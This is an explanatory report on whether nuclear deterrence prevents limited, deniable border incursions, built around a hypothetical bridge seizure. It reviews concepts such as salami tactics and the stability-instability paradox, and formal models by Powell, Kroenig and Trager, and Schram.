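# Does Nuclear Deterrence Stop Limited, Deniable Incursions?

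## What counts as a limited, deniable incursion?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Many scholars and governments credit it with preventing large wars between nuclear-armed states. It is much less clear whether it also stops small attacks. Suppose thirty armed men, in uniforms without insignia, take over a bridge in a border town before dawn. They turn back traffic, shoot nobody and hold the bridge until the next morning. The government across the river denies sending them.

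*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division of deterrence into denial and punishment. A barrier and a garrison that thirty men could not overcome would deter by denial, since the attack would look likely to fail. A promise to shell the barracks that the men came from would deter by punishment, since they might well take the bridge but their government would suffer the retaliation afterwards. ("Denial" here means denying the attacker its gain, not a government denying that it sent anyone.) Nuclear threats deter mainly by punishment.

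A threat also has to be credible, which for Vonk and colleagues depends on whether the defender is able and willing to act. For a nuclear power, ability mainly means a second-strike capability, which is having enough weapons that would survive a nuclear attack to retaliate. When both sides have one, neither can disarm the other by striking first, and each is certain to suffer catastrophic damage in return. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, calls this condition mutual vulnerability. It helps deter all-out nuclear war, but it also casts doubt on the defender's willingness to use nuclear weapons over one bridge, because doing so would invite the destruction of its own cities, and the attacker knows this. The doubt is greater under extended deterrence, or a nuclear umbrella, in which a state threatens retaliation to protect an ally, because its leaders would be taking that risk for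 a bridge in another country.

### Smallness and deniability

Two features of the seizure make it hard to deter, and official definitions tend to treat them as one. The US Defense Department's 2022 strategy, for example, lists deniable activities and "incremental coercive measures" in a single sentence about how rivals operate. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a glossary for American intelligence agencies, reprints that sentence.

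A limited incursion is a use of force in which the stakes are far too small to threaten the target state's survival. In this case, the defender loses one bridge for one day, and almost any military response would lead to greater losses. An incursion is deniable if the attacker can dispute that it acted, or that it meant to, whether or not anyone believes the denial. Deniability makes it less certain who acted or why, so the defender may strike the wrong party, or its allies may think it started the fighting.

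Deniability and limited stakes also call for different remedies. A camera that identifies the men's regiment makes the incursion harder to deny but doesn't make the bridge more valuable. A treaty that declares every bridge vital is meant to address the limited stakes, and it would not help identify the men.

| | Open | Deniable |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | China's patrols and construction work around the Spratly archipelago in the South China Sea | A patrol enters a restricted area and its government says that it went there by mistake |
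| **Large** | Russia's 2008 intervention in Georgia | Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 |

Both examples in the top row come from *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article that models how states expand without provoking a major war. In Georgia, Russia used massed conventional arms and did not conceal whose forces they were, according to an article in E-International Relations. Crimea is in the bottom row because of its size. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts it at about 10,000 square miles and two million people. The line between the rows is a matter of judgment because a series of minor steps, such as China's building work, can add up to something that isn't minor.

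The bridge belongs in the top-right cell, and comparing it with the neighboring cells can help explain why deterrence fails. If nuclear weapons also fail to stop small seizures that the attacker openly admits to, deniability cannot be the main reason for the failure. If attackers get away with large deniable seizures but would not dare a large open one, small size cannot be the only reason.

### Three kinds of denial

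"Deniable" covers at least three situations, and they leave the defender ignorant of different things.

In one kind of deniable incursion, nobody outside the attacking government knows who carried it out. The attackers may have left before anyone arrives, or someone may have cut an undersea cable while forty ships were in the area. The defender knows at least that the operation took place. The National Intelligence Council calls an operation "detectible" if its existence can be established conclusively even when its sponsor cannot. Better sensors or informants might supply the missing evidence of who was responsible.

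In another kind of case, everyone knows who did it and the government denies it anyway. The men on the bridge carry their army's standard rifle and speak with the accent of the far bank, but their government says they are volunteers or angry locals. The usual example is Russia's use of soldiers without insignia in Ukraine in 2014. C4ISRNET's *Why DoD leaders are increasingly worried about the gray zone* (2018) says the plain uniforms complicated attribution and let the Kremlin distance itself from the operation. More evidence helps less in such a case, because the defender's intelligence service may already be sure who is responsible. The defender still has to persuade allies who would rather not believe it.

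The attacker can also admit that the men, or the missile, were its own and call the whole thing an accident. The dispute then shifts from who did it to whether it was intended. *Salami Tactics* quotes Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of nuclear strategy, on how this helps an attacker: "One tests the seriousness of a commitment by probing it in a noncommittal way." If the defender resists, the attacker says that the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized, and withdraws without having backed down. The excuse is plausible because real accidents also happen. To refute it, the defender would need to know what orders the patrol had, which a photograph of the bridge can't show.

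In this report, attribution means establishing both who carried out an act and whether they intended it. The National Intelligence Council defines it as identifying the actors responsible for an operation, which is too narrow for the claimed accident, where the actor is known from the start.

### Fait accompli, salami tactics and gray zone

Writers often use these three terms for the same events, but they describe different aspects of them.

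In a fait accompli, one side takes something by surprise in a single move, and the other must either accept the loss or escalate to undo it. *Salami Tactics* stresses that this shifts the burden of decision. Borrowing from Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, it describes the former defender as the potential challenger, since that side must now start the next, more dangerous round. The move need not be small, deniable or even military. As War on the Rocks notes, the stock examples include Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was neither gradual nor coercive.

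Salami tactics are a series of such moves, each too small to justify a serious response. The phrase goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of having cut away his domestic rivals like slices of salami. *Salami Tactics* lists four features: a lasting rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope, and the prospect of repetition. It defines the tactic as a policy, not an outcome, so a state that attempts one such move and fails has still used it. One bridge is not worth a war, but a defender who expects to lose a bridge every year has a reason to fight over the first. An attacker therefore has a reason to insist that this bridge is the last.

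The gray zone covers hostile action that stays below what the target treats as war, which includes far more than seizing territory. The National Intelligence Council's list of possible gray-zone activities runs from cyber attacks and sabotage to embargoes and the abuse of international law. Gray-zone action doesn't have to be deniable either, since a US statute quoted in the lexicon places it on a scale from covert to open operations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) objects that a common definition, hostile steps calculated to stay below the level that would trigger an armed response, covers essentially everything a state does short of starting or fighting a war. The objection seems right, because the term indicates roughly how violent an episode was but very little about what anyone took or whether they admitted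 it.

If the thirty men dig in and stay, their seizure of the bridge is a fait accompli. If another group takes the next bridge downstream in the spring, the attacker is using salami tactics. Both seizures remain in the gray zone as long as the town's government treats them as police matters. If the government declared war over the first bridge, that seizure would no longer be in the gray zone.

### Whose weapons deter whom

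If both governments have nuclear weapons, any clash between them might grow into something worse. That risk gives the attacker a reason not to send the men, but it also gives the defender a reason not to throw them out. So nuclear weapons can protect the status quo, but they can also protect a revisionist state (one that wants to change the existing distribution of territory or influence) from the consequences of doing so.

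Kurita explains how this second effect would work for a revisionist state with the weaker conventional army. Such a state might face destruction in a full-scale conventional war, and it could then be rational for it to use nuclear weapons even though retaliation would surely follow. Its stronger opponent can foresee this, and so does not launch the large counterattack it otherwise would have. The weaker state can therefore probe along a disputed front line or use paramilitaries and proxies.

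The attacker's nuclear arsenal offers only partial protection, however. As Kurita also argues, the attacker does not want a nuclear war either, and its threats are least convincing against a proportionate response. Its arsenal might keep an armored division from crossing the river, but it seems unlikely to stop a company of infantry that retakes the bridge and goes no further. Both sides' nuclear threats are weaker against small actions, so who benefits may depend on which side has soldiers near the bridge.

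### Four meanings of "deterrence holds"

A claim that deterrence held, in a case like this one, can mean any of four things:

- **Prevent:** there was no incursion.
- **Cap:** there was one, but it was smaller than it would otherwise have been.
- **Reverse:** the attacker made a gain and then lost it again.
- **Contain:** whatever happened to the bridge, the conflict did not become nuclear war.

By the first standard deterrence failed, because the men came. (Vonk and colleagues report a more forgiving version, in which deterrence is cumulative and a single transgression does not amount to failure. The number of incursions over ten years would then matter more than this one.)

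It is harder to judge whether the threat limited the attack. The attacker held a bridge for a day when it might have taken the town for good. The researchers at E-International Relations would be inclined to call that a success, since they regard deterrence as a matter of degree and an enemy that holds back as partly deterred. But the threat limited the attack only if the attacking government wanted more than a bridge for a day and gave up the rest for fear of escalation.

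The bridge's owner had it back by the second morning, so the seizure was reversed. Whether threats caused this depends on why the men left. They may have left because the defender massed troops behind the town. In that case a threat did undo the seizure, although strategists would strictly call that compellence, Schelling's word for making an opponent change what it is already doing. Or the men may have had orders to stay one night. The seizure was also contained, in the sense that nobody used a nuclear weapon, but that standard is so easy to meet that a ten-year occupation could have met it too.

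A different ending would change the results. If the men stay and the town's government gives up the bridge, prevention and reversal have failed, while the cap and containment may both have held. If instead the defender storms the bridge, both armies pour in, and the old border is restored after a month of fighting, reversal and containment have held but the cap has failed badly.

Much of the disagreement about small incursions comes from people using different meanings of these terms. In a 2018 briefing from the research firm NSI, the political scientist Dan Altman warns that being able to credibly deter a brute-force attack does not imply being able to credibly deter a fait accompli. In the terms above, a good record on the cap is poor evidence about prevention. Altman also thought a miscalculated fait accompli was probably the most likely route to war with Russia or China, so a failure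 of prevention can put containment at risk too.

### Strategic stability

No agreed definition exists for the condition that nuclear deterrence supposedly produces between two well-armed rivals. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds that none has ever emerged. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, passes on three uses of the term that Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks, had noticed:

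1. Neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability).
2. Nuclear-armed states are not in armed conflict with one another.
3. States in a region, or in the world, enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

Governments switch between these senses of "stability." Acton counted 49 uses of "stable," "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review. The review defines none of these terms, but most of the uses fit the narrowest sense. Russia's military doctrine of the same year seems to him closer to the second sense. Some Chinese writers doubt that the concept applies to China and the United States, because they think it requires a balance that the two countries did not have.

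Acton's definition is narrower than any of Warner's. It limits instability to changes in nuclear posture, including nuclear use, that a state makes because it fears its adversary might go first. Firing a nuclear weapon to rescue a losing conventional campaign would count as instability under Warner's narrowest definition but not under Acton's. This matters for small incursions because a fight over a bridge could lead to nuclear use in this way, with neither side afraid of a surprise attack.

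Here, strategic stability means a condition in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first. The Atlantic Council uses nearly the same wording and ties the condition to secure second-strike forces. In a discussion summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Elbridge Colby objected to definitions of this type, arguing that a narrow focus on avoiding nuclear use can undermine the deterrence of major conventional war. That is a fair warning against making narrow stability the only goal of policy, but a weaker objection to the definition, which does not say that stability is all that matters.

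The broader senses of strategic stability would also settle the main question by definition. If strategic stability meant the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, any firefight on the bridge would show that stability had broken down, so nobody could ask whether stability had encouraged it. The narrow definition allows stability and the firefight to exist together, as the stability-instability paradox requires. The paradox is the claim that stability at the nuclear level makes violence at lower levels more likely.

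## How could a nuclear threat deter a small seizure?

For nuclear weapons to protect the bridge, the neighboring government would have to believe that someone might use them over a bridge. The case against that goes like this:

1. Both governments have a second-strike capability, so a nuclear strike on the attacker would bring a nuclear strike in return.
2. If the defender does nothing, it loses one bridge.
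3. No leader who compared those two outcomes would choose to strike.
4. The attacker can work this out as well.
5. So the nuclear threat should not deter the seizure.

Some officials have accepted a version of this conclusion for far larger attacks. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis quotes former US defense secretary Robert McNamara as writing that the "sole purpose" of strategic nuclear forces was to deter the other side from using its own first. On that view, they would not deter an invasion by a tank army, let alone a seizure by thirty men.

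Governments usually dispute the second premise by arguing that more than the bridge is at stake. Schelling illustrates this in *Arms and Influence* (1966) by imagining that the Soviet Union takes California. If Washington let it go, nobody could persuade Moscow that the United States would fight for Oregon, Florida or Massachusetts. The defender's main loss is its neighbor's belief that it will fight for the rest of its territory. The model in *Salami Tactics* includes this loss. In it, the defender accepts a seizure when the harm from retaliating would outweigh the present and future influence that retaliating would save. When Hitler annexed Austria, his appeal to national self-determination helped make the future loss look small.

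Concern for the future could justify sending a battalion to the bridge, but it's much harder to see how that concern could justify losing the capital. Premise 3 therefore holds as long as the only choices are accepting the seizure and fighting a nuclear war.

### A risk that nobody decides to take

Schelling's answer was that nuclear war can start without anyone choosing it. Suppose the defender sends a company to retake the bridge. The attacker reinforces, a shell lands on a barracks across the river, and an aircraft strays toward a missile base whose commander has lost contact with his capital. Most such episodes would end early, but both governments know before the first shot that a few might escalate to nuclear war.

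Schelling (1980) calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance," the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Competing by raising such a shared risk is called brinkmanship. It gets around the credibility problem because the defender threatens something it might do. Retaking the bridge with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is very dangerous, but leaders can imagine ordering it. A more dangerous response frightens the attacker more but is harder to believe, a trade-off that Robert Powell and Peter Schram have since modeled formally.

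Jervis likewise thought that limited uses of force could grow into all-out war even if neither side wanted it. He called the chance significant but impossible to quantify. He also thought the speed of nuclear destruction mattered, because governments in a long conventional war can negotiate before their losses become unbearable, while a nuclear war could do its damage within days or hours.

Much depends on whether the defender already has soldiers at the bridge. A tripwire is a small force stationed where an attacker would have to fight it. Schelling observed that a tripwire can threaten a response out of all proportion to what it protects, because the response is never carried out if the threat works. With a tripwire in place, the attacker has to make the first dangerous move. If the bridge is empty when the thirty men arrive, they can take it without a clash, and the defender must then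 start one. In Schelling's comparison, a driver can block a road by parking in it, but a driver who threatens a collision to make a parked car move has to be going too fast to stop.

### Fifty bridges

Schelling also described how an attacker could get around such a threat. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. International commitments are similarly vague. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the border, so its commitment has some threshold below which it does not operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that is. An attacker can stay below it, for instance by sending "volunteers." If no one objects, the trespass becomes a precedent and the threshold rises.

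Brinkmanship may fail to deter an attacker that decides on one small seizure at a time, even if the risk of the whole campaign would deter it. Suppose each bridge an attacker seizes carries an independent 1 percent risk of nuclear war. An attacker that takes fifty bridges avoids war with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the whole campaign carries a risk of about 39 percent. A government deciding in advance whether to take all fifty might well refuse those odds. But if it decides one bridge at a time, it faces only a 1 percent risk at each decision, even at the fiftieth bridge, because the earlier risks have already passed.

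How much the 39 percent risk of nuclear war restrains an attacker depends on how it reasons. Suppose it measures all gains and losses in bridges and would lose everything it had seized if nuclear war broke out. Seizing one bridge is a good gamble if its other losses in the war would be equivalent to fewer than 99 bridges. A firm plan to seize fifty is a good gamble if those other losses would be equivalent to fewer than about 77. The thresholds are fairly close because the possible gains grow along with the risk. The 39 percent figure mostly restrains leaders who treat a 1 percent risk as zero but cannot dismiss a 39 percent risk.

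No sensible government would accept a nuclear war in exchange for 99 bridges, so a real 1 percent risk of nuclear war should stop it from seizing even the first. An attacker that goes ahead presumably thinks the risk is far smaller. But if the risk is one in 100,000 per bridge, seizing fifty bridges carries a total risk of only about one in 2,000. A risk low enough to make seizing one more bridge tempting would therefore also make a long campaign look fairly safe.

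The risks may not be independent, though. According to *Salami Tactics*, frequent and brazen seizures make an attacker seem impossible to satisfy, and its rival may then accept large sacrifices to stop it. If so, the risk rises with each bridge, and this seems the most likely way for nuclear danger to end a long campaign. The risk could also fall if both armies get used to the intrusions.

Schelling thought salami tactics sometimes failed. He suspected that the Korean War began as a probe that its planners hoped was too small to trigger an American response, and he thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much it could add in Cuba before provoking one. He suggested that defenders build a reputation for "being occasionally unreasonable," so that no attacker could be sure which loophole was safe. That might deter some probes, but the defender would risk overreacting.

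### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965, a year before *Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew a gloomier conclusion. He argued, in a passage that Kurita quotes, that two rivals feel freer to start a conventional war once each understands that neither can disarm the other. Small wars become safer, and so more likely, when neither side fears that a border fight could set off a disarming first strike.

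Snyder was thinking of Cold War Europe. Western strategists assumed that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had stronger conventional forces there, so NATO relied on an American threat to retaliate against the Soviet homeland. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal. Kurita makes the general point that competition below the nuclear level then becomes quite close to what it would be if neither side had nuclear weapons, and the stronger army has room to act.

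Jervis put the idea more briefly in 1984, arguing that the more firmly the balance rules out total nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it becomes (quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2010). There is some statistical support for this. In a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) find that several measures of nuclear stability are associated with a substantial increase in the probability of conventional conflict. But conventional conflict is a much broader category than small, deniable seizures, so the finding may not apply to them.

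The premise of the paradox is also open to doubt. Arms Control Wonk points out that Washington and Moscow saw greater dangers as their nuclear competition accelerated. If they never felt safe from nuclear war, a feeling of safety can't explain how they acted in smaller conflicts. But the same post grants that the threat of nuclear retaliation worked as a kind of insurance policy, which left both governments free to fight proxy wars and provoke crises.

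A deeper objection is that the paradox and brinkmanship make opposite assumptions. In the paradox, leaders are willing to start small wars because they trust that a firm barrier will keep those wars from becoming nuclear, whereas in brinkmanship small wars are frightening because no such barrier exists. The defender can manipulate the risk of nuclear war only if the fighting at the bridge might escalate, and in that case the attacker can't count on a safely limited war. The two accounts can't both be fully true of the same crisis, although each could be partly true if the barrier is unreliable. Snyder placed the barrier before all-out nuclear war, not between conventional and nuclear weapons, since the passage that Kurita quotes lists "the limited use of nuclear weapons" among the things that stability makes more likely.

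### Which logic applies when

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued in 2019 that these theories describe different crises. They sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and by how far leaders can control escalation. That yields four models:

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
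| **Weak incentive to go first** | *Stability-instability:* nuclear use is least likely, and conventional strength decides the outcome (India and China at Doklam, 2017) | *Brinkmanship:* nuclear war could come through loss of control, and the more resolute side prevails (Cuba, 1962) |
| **Strong incentive to go first** | *Staircase:* a leader might deliberately use nuclear weapons as one step in an escalating fight (India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999) | *Firestorm:* nuclear war could come either way, and the nuclear balance matters most (a possible US-North Korean crisis) |

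There is an incentive to use nuclear weapons first when one side's arsenal might not survive an attack, or when a state plans to use them to make up for a weaker army, but leaders also have to perceive that incentive. Control depends on who can order a launch, whether each side knows the other's red lines, how near the fighting is to nuclear forces, and whether the two governments can talk.

By these criteria, the location of the bridge may matter more than its value. If the bridge crossed a remote stretch of river, and both sides had secure arsenals and a working hotline, the thirty men would start a stability-instability crisis. If it carried the only road to a nuclear bomber base, the seizure could start a brinkmanship crisis, or a firestorm crisis if the defender thought it was about to lose the bombers.

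Bell and Macdonald expect leaders to enter the safest kind of crisis, which they call stability-instability, over unimportant stakes and the most dangerous kind only over vital ones. Small seizures should therefore mostly lead to stability-instability crises. This prediction is sensible, but it requires the attacker to know in advance which kind of crisis it will face, and Bell and Macdonald accept that leaders can misjudge this. The problem may be worse for small seizures, because clear red lines are one of their conditions for controlling a crisis and few governments draw them around minor places such as an obscure bridge.

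### When nuclear danger helps the weaker side

In the Europe Snyder described, the state that wanted to change the map was also thought to have the stronger army. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) considers the reverse case, in which Pakistan wants to change the territorial status quo in Kashmir but India has the stronger forces. Kapur defines strategic stability as a low probability that conventional war will become nuclear, whereas some readers of Snyder take the term to concern first strikes.

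If a conventional war were very unlikely to turn nuclear, Pakistan would have strong reason not to provoke India. According to Kapur, Pakistan might do well in the first few weeks of such a war, because India spreads its forces out in peacetime and could not use them all at once. But after about six weeks India could field roughly 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21, and over some months it could win decisively. If India were confident that the war would stay conventional, it could therefore defeat any Pakistani incursion.

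So a weaker revisionist state needs the nuclear danger to be low when it seizes territory and higher if its neighbor responds with full-scale war. In Kapur's account, a limited fight is unlikely to bring an immediate nuclear confrontation, but a full-scale conventional war might. Suppose that seizing the bridge carries a one-in-10,000 risk of nuclear war, and that invading the attacker's country in response carries a one-in-ten risk. The attacker takes the small risk, and its stronger neighbor must then decide whether to take the larger one. The danger may also bring in foreign mediators, who might obtain a better settlement than the weaker state could get by itself.

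This works only up to a point, because Pakistan would not dare launch even a limited attack if it were likely to trigger nuclear use at once. In Cold War Europe, more nuclear danger was supposed to discourage attacks rather than encourage them. The United States stationed tripwire forces and short-range nuclear weapons there partly to make a Soviet invasion more likely to turn nuclear.

Kapur complains that scholars use the term "stability-instability paradox" for both mechanisms. Some say that fear of escalation permits small wars in South Asia, and others say that the absence of that fear does. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Kurita attributes the weaker side's boldness to stability, but only in the narrow sense of stability against first strikes. Both accounts can be right about the same two countries, because secure arsenals don't rule out nuclear use by the side that is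 losing a conventional war.

### What each account predicts for the bridge

If nothing solves the credibility problem, nuclear weapons do not deter small seizures. The thirty men come whenever the local garrison looks weak, about as often as they would if neither country had nuclear weapons.

Snyder's paradox predicts more seizures once both nuclear arsenals are secure, mainly by the state with the stronger army. It also implies that this state has little nuclear reason to hide what it is doing. If its leaders trust that a border fight will stay limited, they gain no safety by sending soldiers in unmarked uniforms, and any denial is aimed at courts, allies or trading partners.

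Brinkmanship predicts fewer seizures, at least where soldiers are already on the bridge and taking it would mean a fight. It also predicts that attackers will look for empty bridges and leave if someone resists. Deniability helps them because it makes leaving easier. The risk of war may therefore prevent an attack on a guarded bridge, or limit one that has begun, but may do little to protect an unguarded bridge.

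Kapur's mechanism predicts that the weaker state will make seizures small enough to avoid an immediate nuclear crisis, and that its neighbor will fight for the bridge but not invade. The nuclear danger would limit the neighbor's response more than it limits the seizure. If both governments became more confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, Snyder's paradox implies that a stronger revisionist state should seize more bridges, while Kapur's mechanism implies that a weaker one should seize fewer.

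## What do formal models predict when the stake is small?

Snyder's paradox and Kapur's mechanism can both sound right because neither specifies exactly how fast nuclear risk grows as a fight gets bigger, or how much each government would give up to avoid that risk. A formal model must specify both. Researchers can then vary the size of the stake and see whether nuclear risk deters an incursion or protects the intruders from retaliation.

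### How much force to send

Powell (2015) observes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* that the balance of military strength plays almost no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship. In those accounts, the government willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins, however many troops it has sent. But leaders in some actual crises seem to have faced a trade-off, because sending more troops improved their chances of winning the fight but also made it more likely to end in nuclear war.

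Powell builds this trade-off into a game between a challenger and a defender. The challenger decides how much force to bring, knowing that more force raises both its chance of winning and the nuclear risk. The defender can give way or resist. If it resists, it can raise the nuclear risk further without changing its odds in the conventional fight. Doing so shows its resolve, which is how much risk it will accept to keep what it has. The challenger doesn't know the defender's resolve in advance.

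One of Powell's main results is that the challenger brings less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. A large force creates a danger that the challenger must face if the defender resists, so sending one is low-risk only when the defender will probably back down. A town's government usually cares more about its bridge than the neighbors do, so in the model the neighbors have a reason to send thirty men instead of a brigade.

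Powell's other result concerns how steeply the risk rises with force. To illustrate with invented numbers (not Powell's), suppose a nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing 1,000 bridges.

| Force sent | Chance of taking the bridge | Nuclear risk if the trade-off is mild | Nuclear risk if the trade-off is sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty men | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A brigade | 80% | 3 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

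With the mild trade-off, sending the brigade is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 of a bridge and sending the thirty men only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the attacker sends the brigade. With the sharp trade-off, the brigade is worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the attacker sends the thirty men. This matches Powell's general result that large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely when the risk rises more steeply with force.

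Powell calls a sharper trade-off a less stable strategic balance and presents the result as a formal version of the stability-instability paradox. He agrees with Snyder that stability encourages large conflicts, since it makes the brigade more attractive. But in his model a less stable balance produces more small attacks, which is the opposite of Snyder's claim as most people understand it.

Snyder's and Powell's arguments can be partly reconciled. Snyder had in mind a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which is about as large as a conventional attack can get, so his argument could hold for tank armies but not for an incursion by thirty men. They also mean different things by stability. Snyder asked whether either side could disarm the other, whereas Powell asks how quickly the danger grows with the force a state commits. Even if both countries' arsenals were perfectly secure, the danger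 could still rise steeply with the force used, for example because their armies and missile units share the same roads and radio networks.

The shift toward small attacks depends on the risk staying low for the smallest ones. If sending even thirty men carried a risk of 5 in 10,000, the small attack would be worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the attacker would not attack at all.

### If nuclear war starts with a decision

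Kroenig and Trager reach a result much closer to Snyder's by assuming that someone chooses to start the nuclear war. In their model, two states are dividing something valuable, and either can start a conventional war over it. Once that war begins, both states decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear first strike.

If one state could destroy nearly all of the other's arsenal by striking first, it would be tempted to launch, and its opponent, expecting this, would want to launch before losing its weapons. Both governments can foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear at once, so neither starts one. As the arsenals become harder to destroy, the temptation to strike first weakens, and conventional war becomes possible again.

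In the equilibrium that Kroenig and Trager consider realistic, a conventional war happens only if one state expects more from fighting than from the status quo, and both would rather fight conventionally than launch a nuclear first strike. Suppose a state holds half of a territory worth 1, has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, and would lose 0.1 by fighting. It wants to fight because it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and has only 0.5 now. Its opponent expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from the war. If either side would lose 10 from a failed first strike, the opponent would prefer to strike first only if the strike had at least about a 93 percent chance of winning the nuclear war. For the stronger state, the figure is about 96 percent. The conventional war therefore goes ahead unless one of them has a nearly perfect first strike.

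This gives the paradox a sound logical basis for wars, but not for small seizures such as a bridge, because the winner of the conventional war in this model takes everything and the attacker cannot seize a small piece and stop. Kroenig and Trager also acknowledge that the paradox can reverse if nuclear war happens by chance and becomes more likely as a conventional fight gets worse, as in Kapur's account of Pakistan, but they expect such cases to be exceptions. For small seizures they look more like the rule, because it is hard to imagine a government deciding on a nuclear first strike over a bridge, and an accident is a more plausible route to nuclear war.

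### Whether to fight at all

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models that route and gives the defender a choice that matters a great deal for small stakes, which is whether to fight in the first place. His game has three steps:

1. The defender chooses a force level, p, which is its chance of winning a conventional war. A higher p costs more.
2. The challenger sees p and decides whether to challenge for the asset.
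3. If it does, the defender either acquiesces, and the challenger gets the asset, or fights.

Neither side can deliberately launch a nuclear strike over the asset, so a war can turn nuclear only by accident, as in brinkmanship. A false alarm might cause this, for example, or an attack on a communications center might convince a government that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate.

Once fighting starts, it's a race between two clocks. The nuclear clock runs at a constant rate n, the nuclear hazard, which is higher when the two sides are accident-prone or are fighting close to nuclear sites. The conventional clock runs at the rate α/(p(1−p)), where α sets the general pace at which wars end. Since p(1−p) is largest when p is one half, this clock is slowest when the two sides are evenly matched. The war as a whole therefore ends at the rate

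h(p) = n + α/(p(1−p)).

Its expected length is 1/h(p), and the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is n/h(p).

The defender's decision follows from adding up what a war would bring it. Let v_D be the value of the asset to the defender, N_D its loss in a nuclear exchange, and c_D its cost of fighting per unit of time. The war ends conventionally with probability α/(p(1−p)h(p)), and the defender wins a share p of those endings. The p cancels, so its expected gain is αv_D/((1−p)h(p)). Its expected nuclear loss is nN_D/h(p), and its expected cost of fighting is c_D/h(p). All three terms have h(p) underneath, and acquiescing is worth zero (leaving aside what the defender has already spent on its forces), so the defender fights only if

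αv_D/(1−p) ≥ nN_D + c_D.

For the challenger, who wins with probability 1−p, the other factor cancels. Facing a defender who will fight, it holds back only if

αv_C/p ≤ nN_C + c_C.

Each condition compares the rate at which fighting earns the asset (left side) with the rate at which it destroys things (right side). Deterrence requires both conditions to hold. If the defender's condition fails, the defender won't fight, so the challenger can take the asset even if it greatly fears war.

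### A bridge worth 3

The following numbers are illustrative. Let α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, so the forces are even. Each side loses 0.1 per unit of time while fighting and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange.

If there is no nuclear risk (n = 0), the defender fights when 0.2 × v_D ≥ 0.1, which means for any stake of at least 0.5. If n = 0.01, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the defender fights only for stakes of at least 5.5.

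| Value to defender | Value to challenger | Without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk (n = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Uncontested gain | Uncontested gain |
| 3 | 3 | War | Uncontested gain |
| 6 | 3 | War | No seizure |
| 6 | 6 | War | War |

The problem is clearest when the stake is a bridge worth 3 to each side. Without nuclear weapons, both governments would fight for it, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 is well above 0.1. With nuclear risk, neither would, since 0.6 is below 1.1. But the challenger already has the bridge, so only the defender has to decide whether to start a war. The nuclear risk therefore prevents a war, and the challenger keeps the bridge.

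The nuclear risk multiplies the smallest stake worth fighting for by 11 on both sides, so it favors the challenger only because the defender moves last. Schram's game has no tripwire, but its conditions suggest what one would do. If soldiers on the bridge were certain to resist, the defender would have no decision to make, and only the challenger's condition would matter. At a stake of 3, the challenger would hold back, so the same nuclear risk would protect the bridge.

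When the bridge is worth 6 to the defender and 3 to the challenger, nuclear risk also deters the challenger, as its advocates hope. The defender is willing to fight and the challenger isn't willing to risk a war, so the challenger leaves the bridge alone. A defender might value the bridge at 6 because it expects that losing this one would lead to losing the next, as in Schelling's example of California. If the bridge is worth only 0.4 to the defender, the challenger gets it whether or not anyone has nuclear weapons, because the defender wouldn't fight even a conventional war over it.

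The model's nuclear loss is only 33 times the loss of a bridge, which is obviously too small. But the two conditions depend only on the product of the hazard n and the nuclear loss N, so a loss of one million and a hazard of one in a million would lead to the same decisions. The chance that a war over the bridge turned nuclear would then be about one in 400,000, and the defender would still give up a bridge worth 3.

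### More soldiers or more danger

So far p has stayed at one half, but a defender who expects an incursion can raise it by sending more troops. With n = 0.01, the defender becomes willing to fight for a bridge worth 3 once p reaches about 0.73. The challenger then stays away, because it would accept a war only if p were below about 0.27. The defender will send the extra troops if they cost less than the bridge is worth.

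If the hazard rises to n = 0.015, the defender needs more soldiers, because it is now willing to fight only if p is at least about 0.81. For an asset worth 10 to each side, the same rise reduces the force the defender needs. The defender is willing to fight for this asset anyway, but it needs enough force to deter the challenger. That takes a p of about 0.91 at n = 0.01, but only 0.625 at n = 0.015, because the greater danger also helps deter the challenger.

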